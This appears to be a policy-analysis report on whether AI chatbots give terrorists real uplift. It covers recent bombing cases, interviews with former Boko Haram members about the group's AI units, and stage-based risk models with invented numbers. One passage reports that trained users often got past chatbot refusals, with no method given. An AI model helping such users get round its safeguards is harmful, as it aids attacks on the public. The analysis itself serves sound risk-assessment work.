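| Delhi, November 2025 | Research on bomb-making | Several members and, allegedly, a large stock of materials | Instructions | At least 13 people died |

The man in Las Vegas was a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces who shot himself inside the Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel. Police described his questions to ChatGPT from records they had recovered, so there is little doubt that he asked them, but any claim that the answers helped him is an inference. An ATF official said the device was less sophisticated than he would expect from someone with that military experience. The soldier had written that he meant the explosion as a "wake-up call", so he may not have been trying to kill anyone else. He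 had far better training than most attackers, and it is hard to see what a chatbot gave him that he couldn't have found with a search engine.

In Palm Springs, California, a 25-year-old man died when his car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic. The evidence that he used AI comes from a criminal complaint against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of supplying him with precursors. The complaint cites records from an AI chat application in which the bomber researched how to cause powerful explosions. It also alleges that Park stayed with him for about two weeks in early 2025 and that the two experimented in his garage. Agents who searched Park's home reported finding bomb-making instructions. Park died in custody that June, so no jury weighed the allegations against him. If they are true, the bomber had materials, practice and a partner with his own instructions, so AI may have saved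 him some reading, but he could probably have built the bomb without it.

Michael Gann's case is a better candidate for uplift, because nobody has publicly identified a partner or a teacher. In July 2025 a federal grand jury in Manhattan indicted Gann, a 55-year-old from Long Island. Prosecutors alleged that he had built at least seven bombs from materials he bought online, left several on rooftops in SoHo and thrown one onto subway tracks. He reportedly told investigators that he had used AI to learn how to make them. If so, he used AI at the step where someone with no expertise needs instructions, and he completed that step.

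Gann may not have needed AI to get past it. American teenagers built simple bombs by the hundred in the 1990s. A suspect also has a motive to say that a machine told him what to do. Gann's reported statement is good evidence that he consulted AI, but much weaker evidence about what he could have done without it.

The car explosion near Delhi's Red Fort on 10 November 2025 was by far the deadliest of the four. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's conclusion that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack. Indian investigators allege that several members were doctors, and police had seized a large quantity of explosive material from the group shortly before the explosion. Indian media also reported that a contact abroad had sent one member bomb-making videos. AI was therefore probably one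 of several sources of instruction for a group that already had educated members, money and materials.

Only the Delhi attack killed anyone other than the attacker, and the Delhi group had the most people and material. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the older record, in which attackers with partners and supplies did more damage than those with only instructions.

The public evidence doesn't show that AI removed an obstacle that would otherwise have ended any of the four plots. It might not show this even if AI had, because police usually publish only a sentence or two about what a plotter asked. His chat history could show that he was stuck for a month and then got a good answer. The most informative records would show him reporting a failure, receiving a correction and then succeeding. That exchange would be more like help from a mentor than a question about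 fireworks law, which he could have answered with a web search.

### Why a count of AI-linked plots cannot show uplift

The broadest list of cases so far is ICCT's, which covers Europe and North America. It includes plots in which generative AI played an operational part and excludes people who used it only to make or spread propaganda. ICCT's October 2026 analysis gives two totals, "at least eleven" plots identified and twelve analysed. A worldwide list would be longer because it would include the Delhi attack.

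ICCT's opening example is a teenager in Montreal whom police arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police say he allegedly used AI in the "potential planning" of it. This doesn't establish uplift, because the planning is only potential and the use of AI only alleged. The rule about propaganda also leaves room for judgement. In May 2025, DW reports, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three schoolmates after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. A researcher could treat the manifesto as part of the attack or as propaganda for it. But using a knife doesn't require a chatbot's help, so including the case would raise the count without adding any evidence about weapons.

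A list like this can't measure uplift, because ordinary people use AI too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 plots a year and that half of the people who resemble its plotters use chatbots. If AI makes no difference, about 50 of the plots will still involve it. If 20 of those 50 plotters would have given up without AI, then a fifth of the country's plots would not have happened without it, but the list would still show 50 plots out of 100 involving AI.

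Trends in the number of AI-linked plots are also hard to interpret. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. They describe plotters using AI to speed up learning, research and planning, and to get step-by-step guidance. This is useful evidence of what plotters now do, but the number of AI-linked plots can also rise because more people use chatbots. If the share of people who use them, plotters included, rises from 10% to 50%, the number of AI-linked plots will rise fivefold even if the total stays at 100 and nobody becomes more dangerous.

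A low count isn't reassuring either. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that Europol counted 45 terrorist attacks in EU countries in 2025, including foiled and failed ones. ISD counted 74 extremist attacks and disrupted plots in the United States in the same year. Even if all eleven of ICCT's plots had happened in 2025, they would be about 9% of those 119 incidents. That percentage is rough because the sources define attacks differently and the total leaves out Britain and Canada, but it is well below the share of young people in these countries who use chatbots. About a third of the people arrested in Europol's count were under 18.

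The most likely explanation is that most plotters' use of AI never becomes public. Investigators may not look for it, or may not mention that somebody asked a chatbot for directions. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that AI companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers each hold different parts of the evidence, with no good way to combine it. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine it. Such a centre could give a much better count of AI use, but it would still need a way to estimate what the same plotters would have done without AI.

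Comparing AI users with other plotters wouldn't fully solve this problem, because plotters choose whether to use AI. Those who ask a chatbot for help may be the least capable, in which case AI would look useless even if it helped them a great deal. They may instead be the most diligent, who consult every source they can, and AI would then get credit for their effort.

The number of attacks is not ambiguous in this way, but so far it provides little evidence about AI's effect. The 45 attacks Europol counted killed six people, and none was a major mass-casualty incident. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 official reports by security services in 23 EU countries and found that the services considered the terrorist threat persistent rather than fundamentally transformed. This is evidence against a dramatic effect of AI in its first few years, but it is weak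 evidence about whether there was a moderate one. It is also weak evidence about 2026, because the services published most of the reports in 2025.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of terrorists using AI comes from northeast Nigeria, where the jihadist group Boko Haram has fought the state since 2009. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the group's rival factions, one of which belongs to Islamic State. A former commander's remark, "God has helped us, and so will AI," gave Juelich's July 2026 report its title.

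Juelich didn't choose her 27 interviewees at random, and could hardly have done so. She had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but she writes in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. Juelich writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that she did the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. Many of the memories were therefore at least a year old, and the models involved were much weaker than those of late 2026.

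The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said the factions used them before attacks to identify captured military equipment, work out why weapons had malfunctioned and improve bombs. During operations, the factions used AI for advice on changing tactics, and afterwards commanders used it to review what had gone wrong. AFP's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* also includes a much more mundane use, tweaking motorcycles. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that the group treated AI as a general-purpose tool for "any kind of questions that come up".

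HSToday reports that, according to one former member, the group's bombs produced bigger explosions after it began using AI advice on their composition. Another said the group once sent 200 fighters on an operation because it had plenty, and lost 60 of them. He said the group learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense.

Former members said foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders to use AI tools. Between 30 and 50 leaders and chosen fighters reportedly attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and kept helping afterwards. Both factions then created specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or the unit and got answers back.

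The chatbots sometimes refused to answer, but former members said trained users could often get past the refusals, which matches GAO's experience in its covert tests. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that their systems are built to refuse such requests and that they act against misuse they detect. Juelich didn't test whether the same users could get past the latest safeguards.

According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that AI enabled any otherwise impossible attack. It is still valuable as evidence of adoption, because most earlier evidence about jihadists and AI came from their online posts. A researcher who reads only a group's public channels will see propaganda but can't tell whether the group also uses AI to fix its guns.

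### Did AI replace dangerous trial and error?

One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." This is the study's most important claim for estimating uplift, because a lone attacker can't learn from serious accidents as the IRA did. If AI advice could replace that experience, it would remove one of the main reasons beginners fail.

The testimony has some strengths. Juelich interviewed each person about twice on average, so she could have checked whether their stories changed. The former members belonged to two rival factions that got their training through different jihadist contacts, but members of both described special units and outside trainers. Several people are unlikely to have invented the same arrangements. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told the outlet that published *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for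 acts of terror* that the findings support his own research.

Their evidence about results is weaker than their evidence about organisation. A former member can reliably remember a man arriving with laptops, but would find it much harder to judge how much the laptops contributed to a bigger explosion. Because the factions restricted access, some of the 27 were probably describing work they had only heard about. The man who spoke of bigger explosions said that "they studied it", which suggests that others did the work. People who have left an armed group may also exaggerate its abilities to interest a researcher, or play down their own part in its violence. The interviews also exclude any bomb-makers who died after trusting a wrong answer.

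The timing also makes it difficult to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes. Juelich says that knowledge of AI reached the group through the same networks that had long carried weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. If one foreign trainer teaches a commander to use a chatbot while another teaches bomb-making, the bombs may improve for either reason. Any difference a former member sees between the group before and after AI may therefore also reflect years of outside help.

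Some of the study's examples show that trial and error continued. The advice to send fewer fighters came after 60 had died, so the group learned from a deadly error and used AI to interpret it. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died practising a manoeuvre that the group had worked out with AI. In that case, AI gave the group something new and dangerous to try. The accident counts against the idea that AI simply supplies accuracy, though it doesn't show that AI's advice on bombs was bad.

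A narrower claim is more plausible. A good adviser can rule out some approaches before anyone tries them, which leaves fewer trials and perhaps fewer deaths. Researchers could check this by comparing how many of the group's bomb-makers died in accidents before and after it adopted AI, allowing for how many bombs they made, but nobody has published the necessary figures.

The factions' spending is a different kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on one man's memory of an explosion. They spent scarce money on AI, including subscriptions, assigned trusted people to it, and accepted the risk that a foreign company or government would read their questions. Leaders don't usually do this for years with a tool they consider useless, though they could be wrong about its value, as companies sometimes are about new technology.

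Even if AI did improve Boko Haram's bombs, a lone beginner might not get the same benefit. According to The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, the group staffed its AI teams with bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. Such people can ask precise questions, notice bad answers and test good ones with the group's existing materials and space. The beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial found it hard to notice bad answers. Boko Haram's experience suggests that AI helps people who already have expertise, which is a different danger from a chatbot teaching a beginner to make bombs.

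### Efficiency or new capability?

Before Juelich's study, sceptical terrorism scholars had argued that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without giving them much new capability. Terrorists tend to favour tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, so they have usually found new uses for ordinary objects rather than relying on advanced science. A chatbot can gather information about a target faster than a person with a search engine, but most of that information was already available. Building an unconventional weapon still takes a great deal of skill. The sceptics found many scenarios in which AI produces a new method of attack, but hardly any evidence that prompting a chatbot leads to one that works.

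They also point to the record of earlier warnings. After 2001, political leaders expected terrorists to use weapons of mass destruction, and later expected them to cripple countries with cyberattacks. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and in the meantime terrorists killed people with knives and vehicles. Security agencies have limited staff, so attention to imagined attacks takes time they could spend on the methods that terrorists do use.

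This case is strong on novelty, since none of the four bombings involved a new kind of weapon and HSToday describes Boko Haram's current use of AI as conventional. But it is weaker on adoption. The sceptics thought terrorists had mostly used AI on a small scale and with little impact. They suggested this might be because groups see little operational need for AI, fear surveillance, or distrust answers that are sometimes false. Jihadists in particular might lose religious legitimacy by relying on a machine, and some of the places where they fight have very poor internet access.

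The Cambridge study challenges nearly all of these reasons. Both factions found an operational need for AI, in weapons work as well as planning. They managed the security risk by limiting who could use the tools. Because the factions used central units and laptops, most fighters didn't need their own internet access. The commander who expected AI to help as God had helped evidently saw no conflict between the two. Jihadists do care about such things, as the sceptics said, but in Nigeria at least, this hasn't kept their use of AI marginal.

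The study does not refute the sceptics' main claim. The group already did almost everything the former members described. It had bombed Nigerian towns, churches and markets for more than a decade before ChatGPT existed, and it knew how to attack a military base. Bigger explosions and smaller assault teams improve on what the group already did, which is roughly what the sceptics mean by efficiency.

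GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, argues the opposite by analogy to "vibe coding", in which people who can't program describe an app to an AI model and get a working one. The information needed to write software was already online, but these people couldn't act on it without help. On this view, AI could also help a lone individual who wants to build a bomb act on existing instructions, so the fact that manuals are already available isn't reassuring.

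The analogy is good for planning and research, which take place on a screen, but much weaker for the practical work. A coding model writes the program itself, while a chatbot can only describe what a bomb-maker must do by hand. When a program fails, the user can paste the error message into the chat and quickly try again. A bomb-maker gets less informative feedback from a failure and can be killed by it. Gann's alleged bombs show that someone may manage the practical work after consulting AI, but people also managed it before AI.

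Broekaert and Clarke, who study Islamic State's use of technology, take a position between the two, regarding AI as a new and dangerous tool that won't automatically transform terrorism. They draw on the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to buy and hide, and work well in combination with other new technologies. A chatbot meets most of these conditions better than almost any weapon does. Cronin's theory therefore predicts that extremists will adopt AI widely, but not how much harm it will add.

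One example is the New Orleans attacker, who used smart glasses to study the French Quarter before he drove a truck into the crowd there. The glasses may not have made the attack much deadlier, since people have long scouted targets with ordinary cameras and he killed his victims with the truck.

Islamic State's "virtual planners", working from conflict zones, used to contact sympathisers and urge them to attack. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers had to some extent moved to chatbots for the support that planners used to give, though he couldn't say AI had replaced the planners. If he is right, AI's effect depends on how many people could find a planner before chatbots.

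The middle position best fits the evidence to date. Terrorists have adopted AI faster and more seriously than the sceptics expected, but have so far used it mostly to do familiar things. CSIS likewise expects AI to lower barriers to planning rather than transform terrorism overnight. Even small gains in efficiency could cause many deaths, however. If an insurgent group kills 1,000 people a year and AI makes its usual attacks 5% deadlier, 50 more people would die each year, about eight times as many as died in all the terrorist attacks that Europol counted in the European Union in 2025.

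## How can the baseline be turned into an estimate of AI's effect?

Better advice adds few attacks if most plots would have ended in arrest anyway, and many if bad advice was what stopped them. An estimate of AI's effect therefore has to take in all the obstacles together. A simple way to do this for bombings is to split a plot into stages and multiply:

completed attacks per year = plotters × share who get materials × share whose device works × share not arrested first × share who reach a target

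Each share is a fraction of the people who got through the earlier stages. For example, the share not arrested is the fraction of people with a working device who are still free when they set out to use it.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues use much the same structure for AI misuse in general in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage from a successful attack. They estimate these without AI, then ask experts how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Their companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), distinguishes between AI making attacks succeed more often, making them more numerous, and letting them reach better-defended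 victims. A lone bomber usually gets one attempt, so a model of bombings can leave out the number of attempts per person.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 people in a country start a bomb plot each year. Half get materials, and 30% of those build a working device. Of the people with a working device, 30% avoid arrest, and 60% of those reach a target:

100 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 2.7 attacks a year

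If AI doubles the share of builders whose device works, from 0.3 to 0.6, the country has 5.4 attacks a year. If AI supplies perfect knowledge, and knowledge was all that these builders lacked, every device works and there are 9 attacks a year. Because a share can't exceed 1, raising the share that succeeds at one stage can multiply attacks by at most 1 divided by that stage's old share.

| Stage | Old share | Most that relieving it can multiply attacks by | Attacks a year at that limit |
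|---|---|---|---|
| Getting materials | 0.5 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Building a device that works | 0.3 | 3.3 | 9 |
| Avoiding arrest | 0.3 | 3.3 | 9 |
| Reaching a target | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.5 |

Nuclear engineers make a similar calculation for safety equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* lists "risk achievement worth" among the measures in common use. This is the plant's risk if one component is certain to fail, divided by the plant's normal risk.

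The limit is the largest uplift possible, and AI's actual effect may be much smaller. It also applies to only one stage at a time. If every device worked and the police arrested nobody, the country would have 30 attacks a year, 11 times as many as before. The first term, the number of people who start a plot, has no such limit because it isn't a share of anything in the model.

### Arrests and new plotters

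A plotter who consults a chatbot may leave evidence. If that cuts the share of plotters who avoid arrest from 0.3 to 0.2, the number of attacks falls from 5.4 to 3.6. At 0.15 it would fall back to 2.7, which would cancel the increase from better devices. But if AI lets plotters avoid talking to people who might report them, the share could rise, and at 0.4 there would be 7.2 attacks. Whether AI raises or lowers this share therefore matters as much as whether it improves the devices.

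Internet searches and chatbot conversations have exposed some people who were planning attacks, but nobody knows how often this happens. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) describes two young men in Belgium who tried to make explosives in September 2025 to attack a public figure and were detected through their internet searches for instructions. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a user's plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, and police arrested him. The chatbot's contribution to his arrest is uncertain. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that he had also sent her photographs of his guns, so she might have gone to the police herself.

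OpenAI refers some flagged conversations to the police, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the company only banned the account, about eight months before the shooting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts only 75 government requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025, for all types of crime. A fall from 0.3 to 0.2 is therefore a guess, and it assumes that plotters use a service whose operator can see what they type.

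Easier planning might also attract new plotters. If 30 more people a year start plots and succeed at the same rate as everyone else, attacks rise from 3.6 to 4.7 a year. But people who wouldn't have tried without a chatbot's encouragement are probably less committed. If they are half as likely to get materials and half as likely to avoid arrest, they add only 0.3 attacks, for a total of 3.9.

AI could also keep existing plotters from giving up by shortening the work. In the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses past bomb and biological plots to estimate how long people persist. Roughly half lasted at least three months, and between 5% and 45% lasted a year. These figures are closer to a measure of how long plots took than of how long people would persist, since a plotter who attacked after four months hadn't given up. If they did measure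 persistence, cutting a year's work to three months could greatly increase the number who finish.

### Subtracting what attackers would have done anyway

The stage model counts bombings, but some of the people who use bombs because of AI would otherwise have attacked with something else. Suppose a gun attack kills 4 people on average, while a bomb works 60% of the time and kills 6 when it does. A bomb attack then kills 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 people on average, so an attacker who switches from a gun to a bomb lowers expected deaths by 0.4. The switch makes no difference if bombs work two-thirds of the time, and it adds 0.8 deaths if they work 80% of the time.

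Those invented numbers overstate how deadly bombs are relative to guns, since in the Western record guns killed several times as many people per attack. They also ignore arrests made before the day of the attack, which are more likely in bomb plots. If 45% of gun plotters and 20% of bomb plotters get as far as an attempt, as the American figures roughly suggest, a gun plot has an expected death toll of 1.8 and a bomb plot 0.7. A chatbot that persuaded a plotter to use a bomb instead of a gun would then save lives on average, even if its technical advice did well in a test.

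AI's effect depends partly on how easily attackers could otherwise get guns. Suppose ten people carry out bomb attacks only because AI helped them. Without it, six would have used guns, three would have used knives, which kill 0.5 people per attack on average, and one would have stayed at home. Their bombs kill 36 people, and their other attacks would have killed 25.5, so AI is responsible for 10.5 additional deaths, less than a third of the deaths that a count of "AI-enabled bombings" would show. If guns were scarce and all ten would have used knives, AI would be responsible for 31 additional deaths.

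### When one stage affects another

Multiplying the shares works only if each share describes the people who reach that stage. Suppose ten of the example's 50 plotters with materials are skilled. Nine of the ten build a working device, and 70% of the ten avoid arrest. Of the other 40, six build a working device and 20% avoid arrest. Across all 50, both shares are 30%, and an analyst who multiplied them would get the example's 2.7 attacks. But skilled plotters are more likely to pass both stages, so half of those with a working device avoid arrest. Counting each group separately therefore gives 4.5 attacks.

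Suppose AI doubles the number of working devices by helping the unskilled. Attacks rise from 4.5 to 6.3, an increase of 40% instead of 100%, because the police usually catch the people AI helped. The upper limit is also lower. If every device worked, attacks would double, whereas under the simple rule they could rise by a factor of 3.3.

The people AI helps might also do better at later stages than those who would have got that far without it. In START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), 14% of plots involved a true "lone wolf", someone with no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with fellow plotters. About 63% of certain or possible lone wolves had some success, against 21% of all plots. If AI mainly helps isolated people who are hard to detect, doubling the number of working devices could more than double the number of attacks. The limit of 1 divided by the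 old share would then be too low, because it assumes that the people AI helps do no better at later stages than the others.

Murray and colleagues make each step conditional on the ones before, and their method can treat a shared cause such as skill as a separate factor. They acknowledge leaving out one connection that matters here, namely that more people may try an attack once it becomes more likely to succeed.

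Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reject the usual multiplication for terrorism altogether because of this kind of problem. Unlike earthquakes, attackers choose, wait and do research. In one example, an attacker has two plans, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with a 60% chance. Without further research, he picks the better plan and succeeds 60% of the time. If he can find out beforehand whether each plan would work, he attacks only when at least one would, which is 72% of the time.

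Brown and Cox call this the lowest-risk case for the defender because the attacker sometimes gives up. Their claim holds for attempts, but not for successful attacks, which rise from 60% to 72%. A chatbot that gave plotters sound advice on whether their plans were feasible could have the same effect, and anyone who tracked only attempts would conclude that it had made the country safer.

Their objection applies most strongly to a single number presented as a forecast. A stage model is still useful for comparing assumptions if the analyst revises all the terms when AI changes an attacker's choices. The substitution sum is a crude way to make that revision.

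### Which of the numbers are known

*Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) found 35 sufficiently specific jihadist plots against Americans in the 9.8 years after 11 September 2001, or 3.6 a year. Police arrested the plotters in 28 of them, and the other 7 ended in an attempt or an attack. Multiplying the yearly number by the average duration of about 270 days gives 2.6 plots under way at any moment. A count of plots under way at one time could mislead, however. If AI shortened the average plot to six months, the count would fall to about 1.8 even though just as many plots had begun.

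Kaplan's *Terror Queues* gives a way to estimate the number of undetected plots from data on how undercover agents divide their time between finding new plots and stopping known ones, but outsiders rarely have that data. Kaplan also excludes plots that fizzled out, which are the ones most relevant to uplift. Europol's 2025 data include 66 arrests for planning or preparing attacks but only 20 foiled attacks, so the number of "plotters" depends heavily on whether a researcher counts people or plots.

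The share of plotters who can get materials is close to unknown. START could tell how far 114 American jihadist plots had progressed, and 70 of them (61%) got beyond the stage of acquiring a capability. That figure can't stand in for the share, because the police stopped many of the other plotters before they had finished trying to get materials, and informants supplied some of those who went further.

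*Arrest.* The figures on arrest are better, though they vary with the definition. In START's data, 42 of the 114 plots (37%) reached the final stage. But in 12 of these the authorities had known about the plot since its first stage, and in most of the 12 an undercover officer had supplied a weapon that didn't work. If those 12 aren't counted as reaching the final stage, the share falls to 26%. In the European Union, 25 of the 45 attacks in 2025 (56%) were completed or failed, and the rest were foiled. However, stabbings outnumbered bombings, and left-wing or anarchist attackers in Italy, who mostly target buildings and vehicles, carried out ten of the completed attacks.

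The 55% success rate in the US federal cases covers only people who had already avoided arrest. It also reflects both technical and operational failures, so an analyst who multiplied by 0.55 and then by a separate share for reaching a target would count some failures twice.

The available data therefore support a model with fewer terms than the one in the example. The federal cases include about 7 bomb plots a year, of which 20% reached an attempt, and 55% of those attempts succeeded. That gives roughly 0.75 successful bombings a year. This number could grow by a factor of at most 1.8 if every attempt succeeded, and at most 5 if no plotters were arrested before an attempt. Both limits count only plots that became federal cases, so if AI rescued plots that would otherwise have fizzled out, the number of plots a year would also grow.

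### What uncertain inputs do to the answer

Analysts usually give each input a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each of the four shares in the example is probably right to within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, 90% of the results fall between about 1.2 and 6.1 attacks a year. If the errors are all in the same direction, perhaps because one pessimistic analyst supplied all four shares, the result could be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 attacks a year.

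Some of this uncertainty cancels out when AI's effect is expressed as a ratio. If AI doubles the share of devices that work and changes nothing else, the number of attacks doubles whether half of plotters get materials or a tenth do. A researcher can therefore know the ratio fairly well and still have little idea how many extra attacks to expect.

Righetti's model of biological attacks by lone individuals shows how wide the ranges become with real inputs. Righetti rates the evidence as good on how many people have the relevant education and money, but poor on how many could do the laboratory work or would want to. In the main scenario, AI multiplies the number of capable people by 11. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because Righetti assumes that people without advanced training are much less likely to attempt an attack, even if AI doubles their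 rate of attempts. The 90% ranges for the yearly chance overlap, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it.

Expert review helps catch gross errors. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve estimates before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is reassuring, but it comes from only one expert, in a field with far more data than bombing has.

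Average deaths per attack are the least stable input. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, note that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next-largest event. Smaller disasters can also shift the average. If thirty working bombs kill 6 people each, one more that kills 168, as the Oklahoma City bomb did, raises the average from 6 to 11. The expected toll of a bomb that works 60% of the time then rises from 3.6 to 6.7, which makes switching from a gun to a bomb look much deadlier. Murray and colleagues say that their own method probably understates such extremes and advise modelling them separately.

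### How long the data would take to settle it

Suppose a country is known to average 4 bombings a year without AI. A researcher decides to announce a rise only if the count is so high that chance alone would produce it at most one time in 20, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one. If bombings happen independently of one another, these are the waiting times:

| True effect of AI | New yearly average | Years of counting needed |
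|---|---|---|
| Triples bombings | 12 | About 1 |
| Doubles them | 8 | 2 to 3 |
| Raises them by 50% | 6 | 7 to 8 |
| Raises them by 25% | 5 | About 27 |
| Raises them by 10% | 4.4 | About 160 |

A doubling would take two and a half years to detect. Over that period, the researcher would expect 10 bombings without AI and would need to see at least 16 to detect a rise. A country whose true average had doubled would have an 84% chance of reaching that number. The waiting time is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the rise. The increase from 2.7 to 3.6 attacks in the worked example would take about 23 years to detect.

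Even these times are optimistic, because nobody knows the baseline exactly. If the estimate of 4 bombings a year came from a ten-year record of 40, it could easily be off by more than the 25% increase the researcher is trying to detect. The chance of detecting that increase would be less than even, however long the researcher kept counting afterwards.

Attacks may not be independent either. Kaplan argues that they nearly are in the United States, where most jihadist plotters started on their own, and cites two datasets on American attacks that are consistent with this. But *Discussion of “Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events”* (2014) cites research in which attacks cluster, with each one making another more likely for a while. Clustering increases the variance of the yearly count. If the variance were twice what independence implies, a 25% rise would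 take more than 50 years to detect.

European totals are noisier than that. Defence24's *Europol and the new terrorism algorithm* gives 28 attacks in 2022, 120 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 45 in 2025. If attacks were independent and averaged a steady 63 a year, nearly every year should fall between 47 and 79, but three of these four don't. An estimate of AI's effect would therefore depend heavily on the starting year, since attacks more than quadrupled from 2022 to 2023 and then fell by more than half in 2024.

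Researchers could learn faster by measuring each stage separately, since many more people reach the early stages than complete an attack. In the example, 50 plotters a year get materials but fewer than three bomb a target. If the share of devices that work doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, bomb technicians would have an 80% chance of detecting the change by examining a representative sample of only about 17 home-made devices. Police in the United States already recover hundreds of home-made bombs a year. They would have to record whether each bomb would have worked and whether its maker had used AI, and publish the totals without details that would help other bomb makers.

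## Does a baseline from guns and bombs apply to weapons that could kill thousands?

AI developers write most of their weapons rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which so few attackers have used that nobody can calculate a meaningful success rate. The record of guns and bombs can be used instead if the same obstacles stop people in both cases. In that record, public instructions didn't lead to many more bombings, self-taught bombers who succeeded had usually practised, and most attackers chose simple weapons. These findings may not apply to biological weapons, even if they are true of pipe bombs.

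### Chemical and biological attempts since the 1970s

Lack of information doesn't seem to have been the only obstacle to mass poisoning. Alexe cites an Indian research institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. If each had carried more than about a 7% chance of mass casualties, 40 in a row without any would be unlikely. Some of the attackers had only one victim in mind, so the upper limit is higher than 7% for those who wanted to kill a crowd.

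In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor who was allegedly trying to make ricin for an affiliate of Islamic State. He had two helpers, a makeshift laboratory and a handler abroad, and he had consulted search engines and at least one AI chatbot. Investigators concluded that he had not yet produced a usable poison, but nobody knows whether he would have succeeded if the police had not stopped him.

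Large groups have had far more opportunity to practise. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, reviews their attempts in CTC Sentinel (2026). Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, and the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers recalled that the blasts killed people but "nobody is dying from chlorine". Islamic State later had some 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's. It made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only at low concentrations. Practice may be necessary for such weapons, but these groups had years of it and still produced nothing that killed on a large scale.

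Bergen also compares two attackers to explain why terrorists prefer simple weapons. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a leading biological weapons researcher for the US government, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. In 2016 a man with no training from any terrorist group shot and killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. The comparison shows how deadly guns are, but it is poor evidence of what an expert could do with germs, because the sender of the letters may not have wanted to kill many people. Some of the letters told the recipients to take penicillin.

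Predictions of much deadlier attacks have a bad record. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a CBRN weapon within five or ten years. Righetti reports that experts surveyed in 2005 saw a 50% chance of a CBRN attack within five years. Strictly speaking, such an attack happened in Iraq within two years, because a chlorine bomb is a chemical weapon. But no terrorist has since used a CBRN weapon to kill hundreds of people, let alone thousands.

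### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make rifles, nerve agent and biological weapons under the same leaders and with the same money, which allows a rare comparison between weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed account of the cult's chemical and biological work. Its first edition (2011) drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises its findings on biological weapons, but is not an independent account because Bleek worked on the early stages of the research.

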